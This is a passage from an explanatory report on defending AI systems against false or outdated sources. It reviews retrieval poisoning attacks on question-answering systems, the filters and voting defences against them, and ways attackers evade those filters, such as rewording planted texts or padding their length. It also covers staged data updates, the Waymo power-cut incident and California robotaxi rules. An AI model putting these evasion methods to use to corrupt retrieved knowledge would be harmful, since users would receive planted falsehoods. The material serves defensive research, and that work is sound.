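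An operator could also trust a source more if its past documents proved sound. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, simulated a system that scores each source on the documents reviewers have checked. Once a source had built up the best possible record, reviewers had to confirm 19 false documents in a row to lower its standing to that of an unknown source. When the system assumed that poisoning was rarer, three were enough, but an honest source then lost its good standing if reviewers wrongly condemned just 1.3% of its documents.

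### Filtering what the search returns

TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues published in September 2026, runs up to three checks on the 50 passages that a search returns. It first converts the passages into vectors with a second encoder, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest group. It then drops any remaining passage whose opening wording is nearly the same as the question's, because PoisonedRAG's texts begin with a copy of the question. In an optional third check, a language model answers the question from its training alone, and TRIS drops passages that strongly contradict that answer unless they show signs of a genuine update.

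The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of correct answers. Both were measured on 100 questions from each set, with five planted texts per question. TrustRAG is an earlier filter that looks for suspicious groups of similar passages.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 76% | – / 74% | – / 82% |
| Attack, no defence | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
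| Attack, TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |
| Attack, TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |

With TRIS, accuracy under attack was within two points of accuracy without an attack on Natural Questions, and within six on MS-MARCO. The gap was 16 points on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this larger gap to the third check removing genuine passages. All the TRIS figures come from questions under attack, so they don't show how many correct answers would be lost by using the filter when there is no attack.

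Most of the protection came from the check for a copied question, which by itself cut the attack's success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. An attacker can avoid this check by rewording the copy, and the reworded texts still almost always reached the top 50. Against the first two checks, the reworded attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions items and 44% of HotpotQA items. Running the third check on every passage cut the Natural Questions figure to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. TRIS also fails when the search returns only five passages, which are too few to group reliably. The attack then succeeded at least 85% of the time.

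The third check's exemption for genuine updates may be a weakness, because CorruptRAG's planted texts pose as updates and the TRIS tests don't include that attack. But without the exemption, the filter would reject real news whenever the model's training was out of date. On ten questions about events after the model's cutoff, the third check made no judgement, so it removed none of the 50 genuine passages but gave no protection against false ones.

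Other recent filters look for signs that one author wrote several passages. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated, without extra calls to a language model. It reduced poisoning across three question sets and six models. But the pattern may be too weak to detect when the search returns only a few planted texts, so a single-document attack is hard for it to catch. It may also discard genuine passages that agree closely.

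Chen and colleagues measured this second problem with their detector, TRACE. It finds the words in each passage that push the model hardest towards an answer, then raises an alarm if the same words recur across passages. At a balanced setting, it flagged 88% of poisoned search results and 13% of clean ones. When at least three clean passages directly supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%, though that test had only 17 questions.

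### Why filters look better in tests than they are

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym investigated how much published filters depend on shortcuts like this, which come from how researchers construct the false texts rather than from their being false. Length is another shortcut, since the planted texts in their medical collection were shorter than about 95% of the genuine ones.

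Two deliberately crude detectors were tested on the medical collection, one that only checks whether a passage contains the question and one that only counts words. Each caught every planted passage and removed at most 0.5% of the genuine ones. If a more elaborate filter does equally well on such a test, the result is therefore not evidence that it detects anything beyond these features.

Kumar and Sahaym then took PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions and deleted only the copied question from each. In a collection of about 24,000 documents, 93% of the shortened passages still reached the top ten. The table shows how well several filters performed. RAGuard looks for passages with oddly uneven wording or an unusually close match to the question. RAGDefender, like TrustRAG, looks for groups of similar passages.

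| Filter | Planted passages missed: question copied / deleted | Genuine passages removed: question copied / deleted |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19% / 76% | 7% / 6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 7% | 15% / 15% |
| RAGDefender | 5% / 17% | 3% / 12% |
| Checking for the question only | 0% / 88% | 3% / 2% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because PoisonedRAG plants five similar texts per question, which remain similar after the copied question is deleted. That similarity also depends on the attack, since an attacker who plants only one text doesn't create it. TrustRAG's high removal rate can be misleading, because it can come from removing every passage. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five passages, with the question copied, nearly all five were usually planted. TrustRAG removed all five for 84 of 100 questions, which left the model with no retrieved text.

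#### Ranking well and still deciding badly

A filter that gives each passage a suspicion score has to score planted passages above genuine ones and set a threshold above which it blocks a passage. AUROC, a standard measure of detectors, measures only how well the filter ranks passages. It is the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

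Suppose a detector gives genuine passages scores between 0.01 and 0.05 and planted ones scores above 0.9, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. An attacker then changes the texts so that they score between 0.1 and 0.3. Every planted passage still scores higher than every genuine one, so AUROC is still 1, but the filter blocks none of them. (These scores are invented.)

Kumar and Sahaym found nearly this pattern in a detector they had trained themselves. When they padded the planted medical texts to a normal length with shuffled words, the detector went from missing none of the planted passages to missing 98.6%, although its AUROC was still 0.953. It had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the padding lowered the scores. A threshold low enough to flag 5% of genuine passages would have missed only 32% of the planted ones, so the scores still distinguished many of the passages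 that the original threshold missed.

Changing the detector's threshold can't help once its scores no longer separate planted texts from genuine ones. When the researchers removed both the copied question and the difference in length from the planted medical texts, AUROC fell to 0.503, which is about chance. These changes also weakened the attack, since only 18% of those texts still reached the top ten. But when the researchers made planted texts by altering one fact in a genuine passage and matching its length to the collection, 96% were retrieved and the detector missed all of them.

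#### Which claims this weakens

Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used planted texts that contained the target question. Five used planted texts with a different giveaway, such as a sentence repeated up to ten times, or a length of 119 to 162 words among genuine passages of exactly 100 words. For six, the published material didn't show how the researchers had built the texts.

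RAGuard's reported results are weakened the most, since its miss rate quadrupled when the copied question was removed. The main TRIS result is also weaker than it looks, because most of it came from the check for a copied question. Bin Munir and colleagues report the higher rates for reworded texts, which better indicate how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The claims for TrustRAG and RAGDefender hold up better for attacks that plant several similar texts, but they provide little evidence about attacks that plant only one.

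Twelve of the 21 evaluations give no false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter would use. False alarms matter because most questions face no attack. If a filter wrongly removes 5% of genuine passages, independently of one another, 40% of questions that retrieve ten genuine passages will lose at least one. A filter can also rank passages well but still remove the wrong ones at a given threshold. That difference has probably misled fewer readers in this field, since only one of the evaluations reports a ranking measure.

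The critique also has limits. It tested only 40 questions per collection and used the researchers' own reconstruction of RAGuard. Its clearest example of good ranking with a useless threshold is the researchers' own detector, and when that test was repeated, a different kind of model given the same inputs missed nothing. Predictions based on the two shortcuts got the direction of change wrong in 40 of 90 individual comparisons. These limits do not undermine the result for the copied question, which involved deleting one sentence from texts that other researchers had written.

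### Answering from each passage separately

Filters such as GuardRAG treat close agreement between passages as a possible sign of attack, while voting treats it as evidence that an answer is correct. Voting therefore works only if the attacker controls a minority of the passages, but it doesn't depend on what the planted texts look like.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know, and the software then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't change how the model reads the other passages.

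This should blunt CorruptRAG, whose planted text can discredit the genuine passages only if the model reads them together.

#### How many false passages a vote survives

Suppose that, without an attack, A passages support the leading answer and B support the runner-up. An attacker replaces m passages. In the worst case, all m had supported the leader and their replacements all support the runner-up. The leader still wins if

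A − m > B + m, which means A − B > 2m

So a lead of more than 2m votes is safe, whatever the attacker writes. With ten passages and m = 2, a vote of 7 to 2, with one passage giving no answer, becomes 5 to 4 at worst, and the leader still wins. A vote of 6 to 3 can become 4 to 5, and the attacker's answer wins. A lead of exactly four can end in a tie.

Xiang and colleagues get a different condition because their main attacker can add passages but can't choose which genuine ones they replace. Two added passages push out the two lowest-ranked ones and leave the top eight unchanged. The attacker can then only add votes for the runner-up, so the leader is safe if it is ahead by more than m votes among those eight. Whether the 6-to-3 vote meets this condition depends on which answer the displaced passages supported. If both supported the runner-up, the count among the eight is 6 to 1 and the leader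 is safe. If both supported the leader, the count is 4 to 3 and the guarantee fails. Xiang and colleagues also cover an attacker who can rewrite any m passages, and for a plain vote the 2m rule then applies again.

A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different answers, so RobustRAG votes on keywords. It counts each keyword once per answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them without the passages. In the tests with short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least a fifth of the answers, with the minimum capped at three. With ten answers the minimum is two, so a keyword that comes from only one planted passage is dropped. If only five passages produce an answer, the minimum falls to one and that keyword is kept.

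To certify a question, the researchers work out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, generate an answer for each set, and check that every answer is correct. This assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

One test of RobustRAG used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, which covers recent news, with one planted passage among ten. For the small model Mistral-7B, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 80% of questions without the defence and 15% with keyword voting. For Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 76% and 11%. Keyword voting didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack. Mistral scored 69% without it and 71% with it, and Llama scored 61% and 64%.

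With Mistral, 38% of answers were guaranteed to stay correct whatever the one planted passage contained, although 72% were correct in the attack tested. The 72% could change with a different attack, but the 38% holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Xu and colleagues found that few other defences had been tested against such an attacker.

#### What isolation costs

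Some questions, like the *DRNOISE* question about a certified supplier that delivered on time, need information from several passages. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to later work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones.

The size of this loss is unclear. Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA under attack, and it answered only 5% of questions correctly. A rerun on 30 questions with the same voting rule scored 53%, and a better setting scored 67%. They could not explain the difference between the first run and the rerun.

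An operator can recover some lost accuracy by giving the model passages in small groups. Another version of RobustRAG combines the model's word-by-word predictions. With Mistral, it lost seven points of accuracy on RealtimeQA, and grouping the passages in threes removed that loss. But ten passages then form only four groups, so two planted passages in different groups control half the vote.

Isolation also takes more computation. Xiang and colleagues found that it made response times 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with ten passages. Bin Munir and colleagues retrieved 50 passages and counted 31 to 36 model calls per question, compared with one for the first two checks in TRIS.

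Voting also requires enough honest passages that contain the answer, and most questions in the test by Zhang and colleagues had fewer than three in the top five. If two passages give the right answer and three give none, replacing one of the two with a false passage can force a tie. In PoisonedRAG's standard form, planted texts fill almost all of the top five, so no vote can recover the right answer.

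Voting can also protect outdated answers, because it favors whichever answer the most passages support. If eight of ten passages give last year's leave policy and two give the current one, the old answer wins. Its lead of six is large enough for the guarantee against two planted passages to cover it. A strong model that read both versions with their dates could often pick the right one, but isolating the passages prevents that comparison. A genuine correction is most likely to be outvoted when it is new and few other documents repeat it.

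Xiang et al. and Bin Munir et al. suggest that filtering first and then voting could combine the strengths of both. The filter would reduce m, and the vote would handle the planted texts that got through. But a filter that removes passages for agreeing with each other could also remove the majority of genuine passages that the vote needs.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a false answer gets through, the operator has to find the text behind it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a user who asks who runs OpenAI, gets the answer "Tim Cook", and reports it. A tracing system then uses the question and the wrong answer to identify the planted texts responsible. According to Xu and colleagues, it scores the stored texts using signals from both the search and the response.

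RAGForensics, an earlier tracing method, uses a language model to judge the suspect passages. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, it detected 85% to 99% of attacks, depending on the model and question set, while TRACE detected 95% to 100%. TRACE was also faster and didn't need to be given the wrong answer in advance. It usually revealed that answer, since the influential words it finds tend to be the ones the attacker planted. But Chen and colleagues used their own rebuilt version of RAGForensics and a sensitive setting of TRACE, and they reported detection and speed but not false alarms.

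The copied question is a problem in this research too. Kumar and Sahaym examined the PoisonedRAG texts released with *Who Taught the Lie?* and found the target question in all 500 planted texts and in none of 9,500 genuine ones. A simple text search would have separated the two groups. *Who Taught the Lie?* covered 15 attacks, so this finding weakens its evidence on PoisonedRAG but not necessarily on the other 14.

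Tracing methods that start from a complaint also depend on someone noticing the error. A user who asks about an unfamiliar product may not recognise a false answer, so the harm may be done long before anyone looks for the cause.

Once the operator has found a planted text, they can use the record of origin to find what else came from the same account, including texts aimed at questions that nobody has asked yet. If the planted text came from a support ticket or a web page and the operator only deletes it from the index, the next refresh will bring it back unless they also block that source or get it corrected.

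## Staged updates, expiry dates and safe fallback

An operator that can't reliably filter false text out of a source can still wait before using anything new. Other people read many of the same sources and often find mistakes or planted text within days. During the wait, the system runs on older information.

### How long to hold an update back

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, puts both costs in one formula. If the operator delays every update by h days, outdated information causes harm of s·h per day. Bad updates, whether mistaken or malicious, would cause harm of p per day if the operator installed everything at once. If other people catch bad updates at a steady rate, after τ days on average, a share e^(−h/τ) of them still gets through. In total,

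daily harm = s·h + p·e^(−h/τ)

Waiting longer pays as long as the extra time removes more risk than it adds in staleness. The two balance when s = (p/τ)·e^(−h/τ), which gives

best delay = τ·ln(p / (sτ))

This holds only if p is greater than sτ. Otherwise even a short wait does more harm than it prevents, and the operator should install updates immediately. With s = 1, p = 20 and τ = 2, the best delay is 2·ln(10), or about 4.6 days, which reduces daily harm from 20 to 6.6. The delay doesn't have to be exact, since a full week gives 7.6, but a single day is too short and gives 13.1.

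The best delay depends heavily on how fast the information goes out of date. For a reference article about the history of a bridge, s might be 0.01, and the best delay rises to 13.8 days. For a notice that the bridge is closed, s might be 100. This makes sτ 200, ten times p, so the operator should pass the notice on at once. The formula fits a one-night closure poorly, because a notice that arrives a day late is already useless and further delay does no more harm.

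An operator could also apply road closures immediately but hold reopenings until a second source confirms them. A false reopening could send cars towards people working on the road, which is worse than the detour caused by a false closure.

Software developers face the same choice with packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. Attackers sometimes take over a package and publish a malicious version, which automated tools then install in thousands of projects. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten such attacks. Eight had an attack window of less than a week, so waiting seven days would have avoided most of them. The package manager npm added a minimum-age setting in February 2026 (Willison, 2026).

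Ordinary mistakes seem to take longer to surface. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) examines when to install security fixes, which can themselves be faulty. Adam Shostack, a co-author, wrote that vendors eventually replaced about one fix in six, mostly within about 30 days. A delay long enough to avoid most attacks could therefore still let many honest errors through.

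*On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) objects that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches. In the model, an urgent correction has a high s and should skip the queue. But the CorruptRAG attack presents a false text as a correction, so the operator has to decide which updates skip the queue by who published them, not by how urgent they sound.

Waiting also works only if someone examines the update in the meantime. Security firms scan public packages, but nobody outside a company reads its leave policy, so holding a new policy back for a week only delays it unless the company checks it during that time.

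### Aviation's 28-day cycle

Aircraft navigate with databases of routes, runways and radio beacons, which governments often change. *Annex 15* (2018), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for announcing these changes. Important planned changes take effect only on common dates 28 days apart. The information has to reach users at least 28 days before the change, so publishers send it out at least 42 days ahead. For major changes, such as a new runway at an international airport, ICAO recommends 56 days' notice. After a change takes effect, publishers must not alter the new information for at least another 28 days, unless the change was temporary.

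This arrangement largely avoids the trade-off in the model. The data arrive before the changes take effect on the published date, so database makers can check the new version while the old one is still correct. The common date also lets pilots, controllers, charts and navigation computers all switch together. ICAO considers this essential for safety. It did not happen on Flight 901, where the crew and the computer had different routes.

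Governments promptly issue a separate notice, called a NOTAM, for short closures, new hazards and changes too urgent to wait for the next date. They must also send a notice when a cycle contains no changes. Road agencies' work-zone feeds would benefit from the same rule, because a missing entry in them is ambiguous.

A separate standard, DO-200B in the United States and ED-76A in Europe, covers the companies that turn official data into databases for aircraft. *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists seven characteristics of data quality: accuracy, resolution, assurance level (how confident users can be that the data is uncorrupted), timeliness, completeness, traceability and format. The supplier and its customer agree on requirements for each.

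The regulator then approves the supplier's process instead of every update. Boeing's data business, for example, received such an approval in April 2023 (FAA (2023)). Without this approval, an update that could affect safety counts as a change to the aircraft's equipment. An approved supplier can keep sending updates, but it must audit itself at least once a year, attach a statement of known deviations to each release, and report dangerous errors to customers and the regulator within 72 hours. It must also warn customers before changing the data requirements, which would help with the switch from miles to kilometres described earlier.

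The standard doesn't cover the quality of the data that governments publish, and it leaves airlines responsible for data they create for their own use. Flight 901's coordinates would probably count as airline-created data today.

#### Where the cycle fits AI systems

The cycle suits sources with a known publisher and changes planned in advance. A company can approve a leave policy in February, test the assistant with it, and switch to the new policy and the updated index together on 1 March. New laws often take effect on a set date too. A robotaxi operator could handle permanent road changes this way if cities announced them early, and use a faster channel, similar to NOTAMs, for nightly roadworks.

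Road changes are harder to coordinate than airspace changes. National aviation authorities have a duty to publish changes, while American road agencies take part in the work-zone data exchange voluntarily. A city can also repaint a crosswalk a day early, because no rule requires it to wait until the map is updated.

On the open web such a cycle is impossible, because millions of people change pages whenever they like, without notice, version numbers or a shared date. An operator can still save its own copies and ignore pages it first collected less than a week ago, going by its own collection date rather than the date on the page. This delay might suit questions about customer-service numbers, where a page that appeared yesterday deserves suspicion. For questions about today's news, it would remove the pages the user needs. It also wouldn't catch a sentence added to an old Reddit thread unless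 the operator compared each page with its earlier copy.

### Releasing an update in steps

An operator that controls its copy of a source can release an update in steps, first saving snapshots of the old and new versions. It then runs automatic checks for records that can't be right, such as an empty field, a lane that leads nowhere or a speed limit of 800. In the Tokyo map experiment, a simple limit on lane width could have caught the lane widened to 5 metres, but probably not the one widened from 3 to 3.5 metres, which is a normal width. To catch that change, the software would have to compare the two versions and require survey evidence for the difference.

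The operator next runs fixed test questions or simulated routes on both versions. It adds questions about the changed documents, or routes over the altered streets. The FAA similarly recommends periodically checking sample data from aircraft databases in a simulator or on a test bench.

After that, a small share of users or vehicles gets the new version. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions a day and an update spoils one answer in a thousand. A full release would produce 100 wrong answers a day. A release to 1% of users would produce about one a day, with a 37% chance of none on any given day. The small release limits the damage, but it also gives monitors little to find. A planted text aimed at one rare question could easily pass through this stage unnoticed.

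Operators therefore have to monitor signals that appear before anyone reports a wrong answer. An assistant's operator could track how often it declines to answer, how often the top-ranked passages come from newly added documents, and how often users repeat a question. For a fleet, requests for remote help are a useful signal.

If something goes wrong, the operator rolls back to the old snapshot. Rolling back also removes every correct update in the new version, including any closure notices, so it helps to be able to reverse changes to single documents or map segments. The old snapshot must still work with the current software, which the operator can only know by testing.

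There are few public examples of this process outside aviation. Waymo has said it tests a map before the fleet receives it, and CrowdStrike began releasing its content files in stages after the 2024 crash. Map makers and AI companies seem to publish little about how many cars or users get a data update first, or what would make them withdraw it.

### Expiry dates

Even a well-tested update gets old. An expiry date marks the point after which a system should stop relying on an entry unless someone has confirmed it again. If an entry changes λ times a year on average, at random moments, the chance that it is still right t years after the last check is e^(−λt). To keep that chance above q, the entry has to expire after

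t = −ln(q) / λ

A road segment that changes twice a year, with q set at 99%, needs a new check after less than two days. A leave policy that changes once every five years, with q at 95%, can go about three months without one. These rates and thresholds are again invented. A check can take little effort, and the interval starts over when a car drives down the street and finds it as mapped, or when a manager confirms that the policy still applies.

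An entry can still be true after this period ends. The ten-year-old safety rule from earlier may still be correct, and an index that automatically deleted expired documents would lose it. Expiry works better as a reason to check the entry and to use it for fewer purposes until it has been checked.

Aviation restricts the use of expired GPS databases most tightly where an error would be most dangerous. Pilots may not fly a GPS instrument approach, a procedure for descending to a runway in poor visibility, with an out-of-date database. They can still use the GPS for the cruising part of the flight if they check the data against a current source, according to Flying's *Can You Fly With Expired GPS Database?*. Flying's *Is Your Data Dated?* describes some further leeway for pilots who verify that no procedure has changed since the database expired.

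### When the source is old, contradicted or unreachable

An AI system can follow the same principle by declining to answer, doing less, or stopping, depending on the risk. The table lists reasonable defaults.

| Problem with the source | Assistant | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| It has expired | Give the document's date with the answer, or decline if an error would be costly | Avoid the road, or drive it more slowly |
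| Other evidence contradicts it | Show both versions with their dates | Slow down, and follow cones and signs over the map |
| The system can't reach it | Tell the user, and don't silently answer from training | Use the last copy until it expires, then accept no new trips there |

An assistant should decline to answer unless its chance of being right is above w/(w + g), where g is the good a right answer would do and w is the harm a wrong one would do. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, and a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. The threshold is then 90%. If the source document has a 95% chance of being current and the model interprets it correctly 94% of the time, the chance of a right answer is only about 89%, so the assistant should refer the employee to the personnel department.

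The operator of a self-driving vehicle can narrow the vehicle's operational design domain, the places and conditions in which it is approved to drive. Waymo did this when it kept its cars off faster roads in areas likely to flood. A car that can't continue even within the narrower limits has to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state available to it, which is usually a controlled stop.

Every fallback also creates a way to attack the system. An attacker who can jam a feed or plant a contradiction can make a cautious system refuse or stop, much as the "blocker" documents did. The operator has to weigh that risk against the harm from continuing to act on bad information. A fallback may also work for one vehicle but fail when hundreds need it at once, as happened in San Francisco.

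### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. The cars read traffic lights with their cameras, so the incident tested their fallback when that input was lost and is not evidence about outdated maps.

Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Sometimes a car also requested a remote worker's confirmation that it could go, and waited for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and it says they worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

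According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

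#### Why the cars stopped together

Hours of normal operation can quickly turn into a jam once requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. In an invented example, 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Cars barely wait when 25 requests arrive a minute, but at 50 a minute the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The example ignores that a waiting car sends no further requests, but it shows why demand matters so much. Cutting requests by a quarter, to 37.5 a minute, would prevent the growing backlog.

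Waymo hasn't published the real rates. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that in March the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, but not how many were working when the requests surged. Each car's request was sensible by itself, but the system was vulnerable because all the cars relied on the same people at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

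Other factors may have contributed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which makes it inefficient to answer requests in order of arrival, because a car at the back can't move until the one in front does. He also suggested that the cars may have lost their wireless connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had hit cellular networks. Waymo's filing gives the volume of requests as the cause and doesn't mention lost connections. An outage that did cut off the fleet would be harder to handle, because extra remote staff couldn't help.

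#### How many cars, and for how long

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. KQED, the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) and *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese) all report about 1,500 or more stalled vehicles, but that figure seems to count stops, not cars, which averaged nearly two stops each.

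In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest, a little over 60. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. The total therefore overstates how often the software could not handle a dark signal. It also doesn't show how long each car stayed stopped beyond two minutes, which Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March.

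Some stops lasted too long for emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way, and cars that obstructed firefighters at two fires. At one of the fires, dispatchers sent two messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about a car blocking the street. Such warnings can keep other cars away, but they don't move a car that is already stuck.

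Waymo's hotline for emergency services was a second fallback, and it became overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The company could have foreseen this part of the failure, because the city had trouble reaching it during an earlier emergency in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

#### Was stopping safe?

A car that stops in a live traffic lane avoids entering the intersection wrongly but may create another danger. Smith has long argued that the industry standard should set minimum requirements for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a system that pauses in traffic where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve to be classified as level 4, meaning able to handle its own fallback without a human driver.

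The timing of the retreat also matters, because cars can't leave an area instantly and those returning to a depot may have to cross the same dark intersections. The city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, though late reporting may explain some of this. Waymo told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. It had already begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities, but stepped up the effort only when it suspended service. A trigger set in advance, such as a certain number of dark signals in one district, could have prompted that step while the remote workers still had time to answer.

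Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which reduces requests. These changes address the cause it identified, and the queue example suggests that even a moderate reduction could help a lot. They depend on Waymo recognising the outage quickly and still being able to reach its cars.

California's regulators and legislators have focused on what happens once cars are stuck. In May 2026 the state asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's expansion in August. KQED reports that a 2024 law requires operators, from July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds. From July 2028, another law will require companies to tell cities when an outage affects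 their vehicles and to send a technician when emergency officials ask for one. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), companies will face a fine of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after such a request.

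## Who must keep the source right

Under California's rules for automated vehicles, manufacturers must keep their maps up to date and direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of an official message. The state's DMV announced the adoption of these rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### Continual and validated

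To run a commercial service, a manufacturer must certify that it has processes for updating its map data "on a continual basis" as the streets change. Under section 228.08(a)(12) of California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the manufacturer must consider reliable public information in these processes where appropriate, which could include a road agency's closure feed. The section sets no deadline for correcting an error and no limit on the number of errors, but the software must reflect a new traffic law by the day it takes effect. A similar deadline for maps would be hard to set because most road changes have no such date.

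A stricter rule applies to cars that someone other than the manufacturer owns or leases. The manufacturer may not let such a car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the available updates that the manufacturer has "fully validated and released". The rule doesn't apply to a robotaxi company that makes the driving system and owns its fleet.

The two duties conflict because validation takes time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers need methods for developing, validating and releasing updates so that the system's perception "accurately reflects real-time conditions". But suppose a manufacturer collects corrections for a week and then validates them for three days. The average correction is 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 days old when it reaches the cars. Daily releases with one day of validation cut this to 1.5 days, but leave less time for testing. They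 also mean that a customer's car has to install seven updates a week. If each one stops the car from driving itself for 20 minutes, the weekly interruption rises from 20 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. (All these numbers are invented.)

This provision also lets a customer's car keep driving itself with a map known to be faulty while the manufacturer validates a correction. Once the manufacturer releases the correction, the car must stop driving itself until it has installed it. The DMV wrote that it wanted to keep cars off public roads until necessary updates are "developed, validated, and released", which seems to cover the validation period too, but the adopted text mentions only available updates. A manufacturer that wants to avoid interrupting its customers therefore has a reason to release corrections less often. The text also leaves open whether an update released to a few cars first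 counts as "available" to the rest.

Manufacturers don't need the DMV's approval for ordinary map updates, such as correcting the map of an approved street. They must apply to amend their permits for seven kinds of change, including a new geographic area (such as a newly mapped city), a new type of road and a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed. For most cars, an application to enter a new area requires 25,000 miles of testing and an updated safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, advises manufacturers to allow for the delay.

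The DMV can also act after something goes wrong, as when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November (Kelety, 2026). It can do this without having to show that a map was wrong.

### A message the fleet must obey

In August 2025 an automated vehicle got stuck near a grass fire close to Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Senator Cortese's office (*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*).

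A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 is meant to keep cars away from such places. Under the text published by FindLaw, emergency officials can send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" identifying an area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable description. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to issuing that direction, so a company could meet it while a car was still inside. The DMV's announcement adds that cars already in the area must exit and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

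The message must include an initial duration, which officials can extend. An early draft of the DMV's rules would have kept the area closed to robotaxis until the agency that requested the closure lifted it. San Francisco's transport agency objected that this would burden dispatchers and first responders, and that under the statute an order expires unless someone extends it (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV adopted the statute's approach. Automatic expiry saves work during an emergency, but if officials forget to extend an order, robotaxis may return while crews are still there.

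#### Who sent it?

A company must follow the instructions in these outside messages, but neither the statute nor the DMV's provisions on them specify how senders must prove their identity. The messages can arrive by "commonly available communication methods", which could include an ordinary phone call or email. Dispatchers, police and first responders may send them, but the list of authorized officials is open-ended.

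The DMV's earlier definition, shown as deleted text in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), described a message "issued by emergency response officials to a manufacturer". After commenters complained that this draft went beyond the statute, the DMV changed it. The final definition, in the DMV's rules on testing, follows the statute and doesn't mention the sender. The two-minute duty still applies only to messages from officials, but neither version of the definition required proof of identity.

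Other provisions partly fill the gap. Manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet suitable industry standards for defence against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". That could cover a forged geofencing message, but this is unclear because the message goes to the company rather than the vehicle. An official who wants to start sending messages must also notify the manufacturer, which has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. The company could use this period to issue passwords or agree on a number to call back, which the law seems to allow but doesn't require.

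A company that can't verify a message within two minutes has good reason to obey it anyway. Let p be the chance that the message is fake, h the harm from ignoring a real one and c the harm from obeying a fake one. Obeying is better if

(1 − p)h > pc, which means p < h / (h + c)
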